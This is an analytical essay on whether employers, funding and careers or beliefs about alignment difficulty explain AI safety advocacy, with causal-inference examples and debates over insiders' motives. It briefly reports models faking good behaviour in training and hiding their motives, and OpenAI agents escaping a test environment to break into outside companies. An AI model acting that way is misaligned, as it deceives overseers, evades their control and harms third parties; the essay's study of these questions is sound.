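# Do employers, funders and careers explain AI safety advocacy better than beliefs about how hard alignment is?

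## The question and the positions people take

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments and companies to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, which many advocates think include human extinction. Advocates work at companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), at non-profit groups, at universities and in legislatures. Some want work on the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, to stop everywhere. Others want compulsory tests, a slower pace, or only voluntary commitments from companies. One explanation for these differences is that advocates disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Another is that their demands follow from who pays them, which jobs they hope to get and which officials will meet them.

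Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, both think AI could kill everyone. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the sharpest human minds. ControlAI states on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that top experts rate the extinction risk from AI on a par with nuclear war. Also in September 2026, Miotti (2026) urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act at once and not wait for another warning shot.

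Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, asked instead for better tools to look inside models, better methods for overseeing systems that humans cannot check, and more "model organisms". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that these are models in which researchers produce misbehaviour on purpose, so that they can measure which remedies work. None of these requests requires anyone to stop training models. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hubinger adapted the piece from a memo to colleagues about research, and it doesn't show what he would tell a legislator. Still, the two men share an alarming premise but put their public effort into very different remedies.

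### What people ask for

An advocacy stance is what a person or group publicly asks governments or companies to do about AI. At one end is the halt position, that frontier development should stop now by international agreement. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, comes close to it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in November 2026 she called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills for such a ban in the United States and Britain. A ban on superintelligence alone is narrower than a halt, because companies could keep training better models as long as regulators judged them to fall short of superintelligence. The difference is smaller for people who think superintelligence is near.

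People who favor a negotiated slowdown want governments to arrange a pace that binds every competitor at once. In the July 2026 Pacing the Frontier letter, over 1,200 AI company employees asked Washington to back such an arrangement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks losing the race and gains little safety.

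The conditional position would let development continue under rules, with limits that apply if tests or events show danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a detailed version on 30 November 2026. Under his proposal, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* summarises it, companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or third parties would test it. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal that week. They would cap how far superintelligence may exceed people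 and raise the cap as safety techniques improve, Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported.

Amodei also wants a slower pace, so he holds parts of two of these positions, and his view has hardened. In June 2026 Anthropic was already arguing, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices were no longer enough. Anthropic's voluntary measures are milder than what Amodei wants the law to require. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company plans to try a 14-day waiting period. Someone who believes a long wait is worthwhile only if a rule binds all companies would behave this way, but so would someone whose company loses money by waiting. Nearly every kind of evidence on the question fits both explanations in the same way.

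Supporters of voluntary standards would let companies set their own limits. In September 2026, President Donald Trump brought executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Amodei welcomed it but warned, according to InfoCom, that one company backing away from its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

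The last position is opposition to new limits. According to The Brussels Times, the heads of Meta and Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, want to press ahead at full speed. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Opponents of regulation commonly call any new rule a capitulation to China, although China has its own AI rules, as KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* notes. Others at a company may not share its chief executive's views, however. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI and that the whole industry would probably have to leave its default path.

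### Alignment, difficulty and risk

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Much of the disagreement is about that last case. Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried about later ones because of limits on what people will be able to check.

Today a reviewer can read what a model did, spot the fault and train it away. Once a system's work is too complex for any reviewer to follow, reviewers can no longer reliably find the faults to correct. A model might also behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. Researchers have already caught models faking good behaviour, but those models were bad at it and often spelled out their motives in their written reasoning. Hubinger expects more capable models to be better at hiding this.

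Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such tasks reward gaining money and influence, and they may produce a model with long-term goals of its own. That model would have a motive to fake good behaviour during training to preserve its goals. At the start of 2024 Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25%. He thinks developers have not yet seriously encountered this problem. He is less worried than he was about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and has cut his estimate of the chance that it alone causes catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%.

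A difficulty belief is a person's view of how hard alignment is and how likely it is to be solved in time. Hubinger borrows a scale from Chris Olah, a colleague at Anthropic, that runs from trivial, through inventing the steam engine and the Apollo Moon programme, to P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. If developers need only train away faults they can easily detect, the problem is at the steam-engine level or below, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. He thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, also holds an intermediate view. According to Reed's summary of a podcast interview recorded in June 2026, Irving thinks the companies' plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

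A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. It depends on more than how hard the person thinks alignment is. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and that alignment would then have a 50% chance of failing. Another is certain that superintelligence will arrive in that time, and thinks alignment has a 10% chance of failing. If failure always means catastrophe, both put the risk over those ten years at 10%, though the first thinks alignment is five times as likely to fail.

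The published estimates also differ in the period they cover and what they assume. Hubinger's covers one decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has given 10–20%, but Common Dreams attaches no date to the figure. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, expects extinction within a few years, but he was asked what would happen if nobody acts to keep AI under human control, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI*. His answer sounds far gloomier than Hubinger's, but the two aren't directly comparable.

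### Why a high risk estimate need not lead to a halt

Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has reason to support a halt only if they expect that attempting one would reduce the risk enough to outweigh the downsides. That depends as much on beliefs about politics as on beliefs about AI. The 2025 post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* lists several of the political questions: how inevitable racing is, how willing China would be to join a serious pause, how far public debate would have to shift, and how practical that shift is. The post gives at least a 60% chance that aligning superintelligence is very hard and criticizes Anthropic's approach, but grants that supporters of a global pause may underrate the danger of AI under totalitarian control.

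Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the last is a belief about how hard alignment is. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely.

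Misuse by people is a separate fear. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists four risks for which Amodei wanted compulsory tests in June 2026. Two of them, cybersecurity and biological weapons, chiefly concern what people could do with a model, while the other two, loss of control and automated AI research, are closer to alignment. A person who fears the first two more may prefer guarded development by companies they trust to a halt that others could evade. Support for a halt also doesn't show that a person thinks alignment is hard, because someone who thinks it is easy may want a halt to prevent mass unemployment or a destabilising arms race.

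Some opponents of a pause even argue that it would raise the risk. One version of this argument, from 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, starts from the claim that researchers make progress on alignment by testing a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would confine them to studying old models. Before 2020, on this account, they had no generally capable system to study, and the theory they produced proved of little use. Proponents also argue that neural networks are easier to shape than children or animals, because developers can read and adjust every connection inside them. Training nudges all of them towards the wanted behaviour, so a hidden plan that does nothing to improve performance should tend to disappear.

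The remaining steps concern governments. A realistic pause would leave some countries out, and the least cautious researchers would move there or work in secret. It would probably also exempt research on computer chips, whose performance for a given price doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips would offer 16 times the performance for the same price after a ten-year pause, and ending the pause suddenly would cause a jump in capability that left no time to correct mistakes. A worldwide pause would need an enforcing authority powerful enough to threaten permanent tyranny.

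Supporters of a pause reply that few of them propose this. They want any early restriction to be a stopgap while states build lasting international rules, and they agree that a brief pause followed by a free-for-all would be dangerous. Hubinger's account offers a different objection, to the step about feedback. It holds that feedback works now because people can still check the results, so success with today's models is weak evidence of what will happen once people cannot. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, which is evidence against the optimism of 2023. A defender of the argument could answer that OpenAI found the failure, disclosed it and began repairing it, which is how feedback is meant to work.

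Every premise here is a claim about engineering or international politics that a listener can examine without knowing who employs the speaker. People can defend this stance from beliefs alone, but it is also convenient for an AI company because it implies that the company should continue its work.

### Institutional position

A person's institutional position consists of their employment, funding ties, career prospects and access to policymakers. Each could affect their stance differently.

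- Employment can limit what a person publishes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they expected to fail this review.
- Funding can make a group wary of a demand that its donors dislike, or keen on one that they favour.
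- Career prospects can discourage someone from attacking an organisation where they or their friends may want to work, and the field has few large employers.
- Access can reward moderation, if advocates expect officials to stop meeting people whose demands seem extreme.

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, after a record offering that raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that caution always costs a company's owners money. Regulation may not hurt them either. Asianet Newsable reports that critics of Amodei's September proposals asked whether tighter rules would restrict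 competition and give established companies more influence over standards. An AI company employee who asks for regulation is therefore not clearly arguing against their own financial interest. Tallinn is more clearly doing so, because he is a major investor in Anthropic and wants a moratorium on further training.

A conflict of interest exists when someone others rely on for honest judgement has a personal stake that the judgement could affect, even if the judgement is sound. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants to reach, usually without noticing. An article in Transformer describes a small field in which funders, evaluators and company researchers are often friends, former colleagues or partners, and finds at least the appearance of conflicts of interest. (The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the largest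 donors in that field.) It also quotes researchers who suspect that people worried about AI may read too much into signs of rogue behaviour. Motivated reasoning can push towards alarm as well as reassurance, and campaigners are as open to it as company staff.

Even a firm link between employer and stance would leave the cause open, since people may choose employers who share their views, come to share them on the job, or keep quiet when they disagree. The cause matters to anyone who has to act on expert advice but can't judge the technical arguments. When Ansari pressed for her pause, she asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn Congress before it acted, treating their warnings as evidence about the danger. If stances mostly follow beliefs about how hard alignment is, she is right to do so, and she should give similar weight to experts at the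 same companies who think a halt would be a mistake. If stances mostly follow employers, funders and careers, the agreement of a hundred experts with one employer is closer to one independent opinion than to a hundred, and the same is true of a hundred campaigners who depend on one donor.

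## How beliefs, employers and public stances can be connected

Suppose a survey finds that AI company staff back a halt less often than AI researchers elsewhere. At least five causal routes could produce that result, and several may operate at once.

### Five routes

The simplest possible connection is that beliefs shape stances. A person studies how hard alignment is, forms a view and asks governments for the policies that seem to follow from it. The employer plays no part, so a company researcher and a campaigner who hold the same view of alignment should make similar demands if they also agree about politics.

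Selection happens when people join, stay in or leave an organisation because of views they already hold. An OpenAI employee, commenting on the post *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, writes that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become stressed and leave. If so, the company would end up with calmer staff even if nobody changed their mind and no manager screened applicants for their opinions. Selection also affects alignment research. A commenter quoted in *No one in the industry seems to think* compares alignment researchers to theologians, who mostly believe in God. If people entered the field because they feared AI, their continued fear is little evidence that AI is dangerous. The commenter would learn more from someone who moved to alignment after working on making AI more capable.

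Influence means that being in an organisation changes what a person believes. Some of the people consulted for *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that company employees may change their minds simply because of those around them, for reasons they would not endorse. The guide adds that colleagues might also change a person's mind with good arguments. Both are influence, but only the first is a reason to distrust the new belief. Company researchers may also see unreleased models, which could justify more or less alarm.

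Money is one possible influence, and perhaps not the largest. An Anthropic employee who owns company shares wrote in an online discussion that their social circle and their secure, high-status job probably biased them far more than the shares did. Another participant replied that people don't notice everything that affects their choices, so not thinking about the money is little evidence that it has no effect.

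Constraint means that being in an organisation changes what a person says but not what they believe. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or mention that the agreements existed. A former employee's silence in those years was therefore poor evidence of what they thought. Even without a contract, a researcher might stay quiet for fear of losing permission to talk to journalists.

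Finally, a third factor such as temperament, training, politics or values may shape belief, employer and stance together. Distrust of governments, for example, might lead someone to prefer a company job to a policy job, expect engineers to solve alignment and oppose a treaty. A 2026 podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi describes off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier companies, a small group of whom were indifferent to a future run by AIs or even preferred it. Someone with that view has less reason to want a halt or to avoid working at an AI company, however hard they think alignment is.

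### Three invented worlds

In this invented example, a surveyor asks 200 AI experts, 100 at AI companies and 100 elsewhere, whether alignment is very hard and whether they back a halt.

In World A, employers have no effect on anyone's views, but worried people avoid company jobs. As a result, 20 of 100 company staff think alignment is very hard, compared with 80 of 100 outsiders. In both groups, 80% of the people who think so back a halt, as do 20% of the rest. A halt therefore has 32 supporters among company staff (16 who think alignment is very hard and 16 who don't) and 68 among outsiders (64 and 4).

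In World B, half of company staff and half of outsiders think alignment is very hard, but a person's stance depends only on their employer. Whatever they believe, 32% of company staff and 68% of outsiders back a halt.

In World C, each group also starts out evenly split. Their jobs then lead 30 company staff to stop thinking alignment is very hard and 30 outsiders to start thinking it is. After that, people choose their stances as they do in World A.

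| | Company staff | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds A and C: think alignment very hard | 20 people, 16 back a halt | 80 people, 64 back a halt |
| Worlds A and C: do not think so | 80 people, 16 back a halt | 20 people, 4 back a halt |
| World B: think alignment very hard | 50 people, 16 back a halt | 50 people, 34 back a halt |
| World B: do not think so | 50 people, 16 back a halt | 50 people, 34 back a halt |
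| Every world: total | 32 back a halt | 68 back a halt |

A surveyor who asks only about stances gets 32% against 68% in every world. Asking about belief as well lets the surveyor identify World B, because belief makes no difference to halt support there. In a real survey, the same pattern could come from beliefs that nobody asked about, such as whether China would keep to a treaty. Worlds A and C still match in every cell, so a larger sample would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, the surveyor needs to know what people thought before they took their jobs. When they joined, 20 of the 100 company staff in World A thought alignment was very hard, compared with 50 in World C.

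Statisticians who study social networks have the same difficulty when friends behave alike, since people may choose friends who resemble them or copy the friends they have. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that researchers generally cannot use observational data to separate these two explanations from each other, or from the effects of people's own traits, without strong assumptions. They also show that simple imitation can create a substantial correlation between a lasting trait and a choice that has no natural connection to it. The task is harder still with data from a single moment, according to *Homophily-adjusted social influence estimation* (2024), which describes methods that use data on the same people over time.

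Those methods also have limits. One controls for how similar two people were at an earlier date and attributes any later convergence to influence. But *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people with ties to each other often share an environment, which may change them all at once. If a company's staff become less worried about AI in the same year, they may have persuaded one another, or they may all have seen the same safety test go well.

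Comparing new recruits with long-serving staff can mislead researchers about whether a job changes people's beliefs. If worried people leave, the long-serving staff would be less worried than the recruits even though no one had changed their mind. Researchers have to follow the same people over time, including those who quit.

Even repeated surveys would not expose constraint. If the 30 people on each side of World C kept their beliefs and changed only their answers to the surveyor, the surveys would record the same shift as in the original World C. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need answers that people gave in private, or after they had nothing to lose by being honest.

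Real studies usually observe people only once. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven current employees of frontier companies and nine academics. The academics were more sceptical that AI would soon improve itself explosively. People who expect explosive progress may seek out the companies (selection), or working there may convince them (influence). Each researcher took part once, so the interviews are consistent with both explanations. The sample also has its own selection problem, because 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

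### What "explains better" can mean

Analysts often try to settle the matter by controlling for belief, comparing company staff only with outsiders who hold the same belief. In World A this gives the right answer, that the employer has no effect. Among people who think alignment is very hard, 80% of staff and 80% of outsiders back a halt, and among the rest 20% of each group do.

The same calculation also gives zero in World C, but there it is wrong. Where people worked changed their beliefs, which lowered halt support among company staff from 50% to 32% and raised it among outsiders from 50% to 68%. Belief is therefore a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, and holding it fixed removes the employer's whole effect from the estimate. The share who think alignment is very hard is 60 percentage points lower at the companies than outside, and thinking so raises halt support by 60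 points. The missing effect is therefore 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 points, which is the full gap between 32% and 68%.

In most real cases, an employer probably affects public stances partly by changing beliefs and partly in other ways. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which a direct effect of 0.35 and an indirect effect of 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 add up to a total of 0.48. A researcher who controls for the mediator, the variable that carries the indirect effect, finds only the 0.35. In advocacy, the direct effect might be an employer's constraint on what people say, and the indirect effect its influence on what they believe.

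*DoWhy* (2021), a paper about a software library for causal analysis, gives an example in which the true effect is 10 but an analyst who controls for a mediator gets a precise estimate of zero. The analyst can't detect the error from the results alone, and needs either outside knowledge of what causes what or a randomised experiment. Nobody is going to assign AI researchers to employers at random, but psychologists have run smaller experiments on roles and financial stakes.

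Controlling for belief can also introduce errors. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) separates the effect lost by blocking the mediator from bias that arises in other ways. Suppose that in World C the 20 company staff who still think alignment very hard are unusually stubborn, and stubborn people are keener on a halt. Comparing them with the 80 outsiders who share their belief, many of them easily persuaded, mixes the effect of the job with the effect of stubbornness. Working for a company might then appear to make people more favourable to a halt. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, calls adjusting for variables that the supposed cause may already have changed "almost always a bad idea".

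Measuring beliefs poorly has the opposite effect, making employers seem to matter more than they do. If a survey in World A, where employers have no effect, recorded the wrong belief for one person in ten, about 62% of company staff and 78% of outsiders listed as thinking alignment very hard would back a halt. The analyst would find an employer effect of roughly 17 points where none exists. A question as vague as "how hard is alignment?" could easily produce that many errors.

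"Explains better" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean "predicts better", and in Worlds A and C belief is clearly the better predictor. In both worlds, someone who knows only a person's belief can guess their stance correctly 80% of the time, compared with 68% for someone who knows only their employer. Belief accounts for 36% of the variation in stances, and employer for 13%.

"Explain better" can also mean "make more difference when changed". In World A, moving people from a company to a campaign group does not change their stance. In World C, working at a company rather than outside it changes people's chance of backing a halt by 36 points on average. Belief is still the better guide to what any one person in World C wants, but employers are the reason people inside and outside the company differ. Someone who cites the first fact and someone who cites the second could disagree about which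 explains more without either being wrong.

Both measures also depend on who is in the sample. In a survey confined to one company, the employer would explain none of the variation in stance, because everybody has the same one. If everyone surveyed had signed the same petition, there would be little variation in stance to explain.

### What would favour each route

Each route predicts something that a researcher could look for.

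- If belief shapes stance, people who agree about alignment should make similar demands whoever pays them. A person who changes their mind about alignment should change their demands afterwards, even without changing jobs.
- If selection is at work, company recruits should already differ from other researchers on their first day, and the people who quit should differ from those who stay.
- Influence predicts that people who start with the same beliefs drift apart after taking different jobs. The new beliefs should show up in private conversation and should not vanish as soon as someone resigns.
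- Under constraint, people should say one thing in public and another in private or in anonymous surveys. Their public statements should change abruptly when they leave or when a legal restriction ends.
- If a third factor is responsible, a trait that researchers measured before anyone's career began should predict both job and stance. Most of the link between employer and stance should disappear among people who share that trait.

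These tests give less clear results in practice. A researcher who resigns and immediately calls for a halt looks like a case of constraint, but they may have changed their mind first and resigned because of it. A third factor that works entirely through belief about alignment would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary selection.

The most useful evidence is a dated statement of someone's views from before they took the job. Joe Carlsmith published one, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) to help write the document on how Anthropic's model should behave. In it, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He supported global restraint on developing it, and thought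 he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee. He is one of the people whose choice a simple story of selection would not predict, since he joined an AI company while thinking alignment was in a bad state.

Carlsmith treated several of the routes as separate risks to himself. On constraint, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, but he conceded that informal pressure might restrict him anyway. On influence, he called people "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they absorb the views around them, and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with his colleagues. He also listed the pull of salary and shares. He would not promise that his views would never move towards those of Anthropic's staff, because he might learn something. If they do move, readers will be able to see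 by how much, but will still have to judge whether he learned something or merely fitted in.

### What a motive does and does not show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses the argument that smoking bans must be wrong because the Nazis had one. The evidence that smoking does harm would be just as strong if the Nazi party had never existed. Likewise, proof that Anthropic's staff oppose a halt because Anthropic pays them would not show that a halt is a good idea.

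Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that finding a belief came from an unreliable source removes a reason to accept it without supplying a reason to think it false. Wishful thinking is an unreliable way to form beliefs, and so is consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, but even the eight-ball is right half the time on yes-or-no questions. A belief's source is evidence against it only if the source is wrong more often than right. Klement applies the same rule to origins that reflect well on the believer. A politician who loses campaign donations by taking a position on gun control may deserve credit for courage, but losing the donations doesn't make her position correct.

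The origins of a belief matter when an argument relies on people holding it. Klement describes arguments of the form "people believe this, and the best explanation is that it is true". An opponent can fairly respond with a better explanation of the belief. Ansari's appeal to the number of engineers who have warned Congress has roughly this form. A critic who shows that the engineers had some other reason to issue warnings has weakened her argument, but not the engineers' own technical arguments. The reference site Fallacy Files similarly distinguishes testimony from argument, since a known liar's word is weak evidence but a liar can still make a valid argument.

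People who can't assess the technical arguments have to rely on testimony. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of halting AI development, compares this to taking a move from Deep Blue, the chess computer. Someone who can't search the possible moves trusts the computer because they understand how it arrives at its answers.

A second invented example shows how much an interest can reduce the value of testimony. A listener thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is very hard. Disinterested experts judge the question correctly 80% of the time, so if one of them says that alignment is not very hard, the listener should lower that chance to 20%. Now suppose that half the experts at a company would say "not very hard" whatever the truth, and the other half are as honest and accurate as disinterested experts. If one of the company's experts says "not very hard", the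 listener should lower the chance only to 40%. If one says "very hard", the listener should raise it to 80%, as with a disinterested expert, because only the honest half ever say it. The pattern reverses for a campaign group whose staff are under pressure to sound alarmed, so the listener should give its reassurances as much weight as a disinterested expert's.

The calculation assumes that the listener knows which answer suits the employer, and with AI companies that is often unclear. When Hubinger published his extinction estimate, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw his post either as a terrible communications blunder or as fear marketing, meant to make the company's product seem powerful. The warning keeps its full weight if it was a blunder, because it then went against his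 employer's interest, but deserves much less if it was marketing. A reader who cannot decide between the two can still judge Hubinger's published reasons for expecting alignment to get harder, because their quality does not depend on where he works.

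## What each side says about the other's motives

People who disagree about AI policy often attribute the disagreement to their opponents' motives. These accusations are poor evidence on their own, because the accusers want to win the argument. But some accusers worked at the organisations they criticise, and a few admit to the same faults themselves.

### Charges against company staff

The most detailed accusation comes from Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to speed up the race they feared, and talked themselves into it. For years their stated aim was to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities. Whether a project serves that aim depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. A researcher who wants an exciting job can therefore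 nearly always think of a scenario in which taking it makes the world safer. Ngo says colleagues who might have challenged this reasoning were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and habitually assumed good faith.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others at OpenAI justified it as a first step towards supervising systems too capable for people to check. Ngo thinks most of the later steps never came, while RLHF helped make chatbots usable. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, taught a model to browse the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, argued that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several safety-minded researchers joined him. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.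 Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way of tackling alignment directly.

Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. Ngo answers with an OpenAI finding that people preferred a model's answers after RLHF to those of a model over a hundred times larger trained without it. Another researcher cautioned that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of the people judging it.

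Ngo is harshest about the "overhang" argument, which holds that building large models early makes progress more gradual by leaving less room for a sudden jump later. Like the case against a pause, it assumes that capability will jump if companies hold back while chips improve. Christiano preferred a world in which training a transformative system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because spending would have less room to increase suddenly. Ngo objects that people used the argument to defend speeding up whatever they happened to be working on, and assumed that something else would stay scarce. Sam Altman also used the argument, but Ngo stopped taking him at his word after hearing that he planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware he had described as a danger.

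Ngo says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also once voted down a post about the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. This is first-hand testimony that an employer can influence judgement, and it is embarrassing for him to admit. But it is only one person's account, recalled after his views changed.

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise capable AI systems, replied that he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He judges those choices by whether they made matters worse. He thinks today's models are far less destructive than they could have been, partly because companies built them from human language. He defends RLHF as a necessary baseline, because without it researchers couldn't tell whether a more elaborate method added anything. But he concedes that the overhang arguments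 look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

Marks also checks his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI company to learn from his research. If so, he is probably not doing it to help Anthropic win. He admits that he has published less recently, partly because some of the work makes models more valuable and he would have to fight colleagues to release it.

Another commenter objected to the logic of Ngo's charge. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. The people he accuses mostly granted that acceleration does harm but claimed that the benefits outweighed it. The commenter argued that Ngo therefore can't show that they failed by their own standards without weighing the harms against the benefits. Ngo replied that nobody can do that reliably. He proposed treating appeals to hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless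 the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. The commenter thought this rule would exclude too many good plans.

One research team found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it tested rose closely with general capability, including benchmarks for RLHF-style alignment to human preferences. A company can therefore report progress on safety by training a more capable model. This measures part of the blurring between alignment and capabilities and supports Ngo's complaint about the label "alignment", but it isn't evidence of what alignment researchers privately believed.

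Readers also corrected Ngo about OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describes how models improve predictably with size. He had taken its publication as a sign that Dario Amodei would not hold back even research that plainly sped up the race. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo had inferred this attitude from Amodei's position as senior author. He withdrew the charge, though he still suspected that the second reader's source was being too charitable.

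Another critic's 2025 list of conflicts of interest is more personal. The critic writes that many people in AI safety have worked at AI companies or still do, and stand to make money if AI advances faster. Many also enjoy machine learning, so the critic is not surprised that they conclude machine learning research is the way to make AI safe. A pause would take that work away. Some people had told the critic that they wanted AI soon because it might let them live forever, even at greater risk to everyone else. The critic suspects that most people who think this way hide it.

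A DeepMind safety researcher replied that if their colleagues only wanted enjoyable technical work, they could find it in plenty of other places, and that some colleagues happily give up credit if they think their work reduces the danger. The researcher would be shocked if half of these colleagues lacked a strong wish to prevent extinction, but thought it more reasonable to doubt senior leaders' motives.

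The two also disagreed about politics. The critic guessed that Anthropic had perhaps a 10% chance of coordinating a slowdown with its competitors if it really tried, and the DeepMind researcher put the chance at 1–2%. Each estimate suits its author's position. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for coordination within hours, according to The Stanford Review, a student publication. The endorsements support the critic's estimate a little, although endorsing an agreement is much easier than keeping one.

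An essay from early 2026 makes this charge against companies as a whole. Its author thinks that most safety staff, and perhaps the leaders, sincerely care, but that a company pays for safety research and publishes safety policies only as long as they cost little. In the author's view, when the research or a policy threatens a profitable release, the company drops it, and the staff either justify the decision or leave. The essay's examples are OpenAI's failure to give its "superalignment" team the computing power it had promised, and Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it commits to as its models grow more capable.

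An OpenAI researcher answered that safety teams can get a lot from their companies if they do not hold up releases, because managers mind delays much more than losing 5% of their computing power. Another reader objected that a company that will grant its safety team anything except a delay gets good publicity in return.

The essay's author asked for cases in which a company had done something for safety that really hurt it, and could think of only Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models. The author expected Anthropic to give way or be destroyed, but also listed outcomes that would count against the theory, such as Anthropic losing the partnership, being badly hurt, and still remaining a leading company. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run looks like another counterexample, but the author had ruled out acts that predictably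 improve a company's reputation or its ability to raise money, and Anthropic's shares rose sharply that day.

### Charges against people who want AI slowed or stopped

In October 2026 The Stanford Review alleged that effective altruists had run a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The Review claimed that the movement's network had exploited three events that summer: the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; the Pacing the Frontier letter; and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic.

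Most of the article's evidence consists of ties between people. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. According to the article, one of Guidelight's leaders has had an Effective Altruism Forum account since 2015 and used to be a director at a grant-maker that received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Two of Encode's funders have links to Jaan Tallinn. The heads of METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, also have old forum accounts, and Redwood shares several donors with Encode. The article also lists marriages and past romances.

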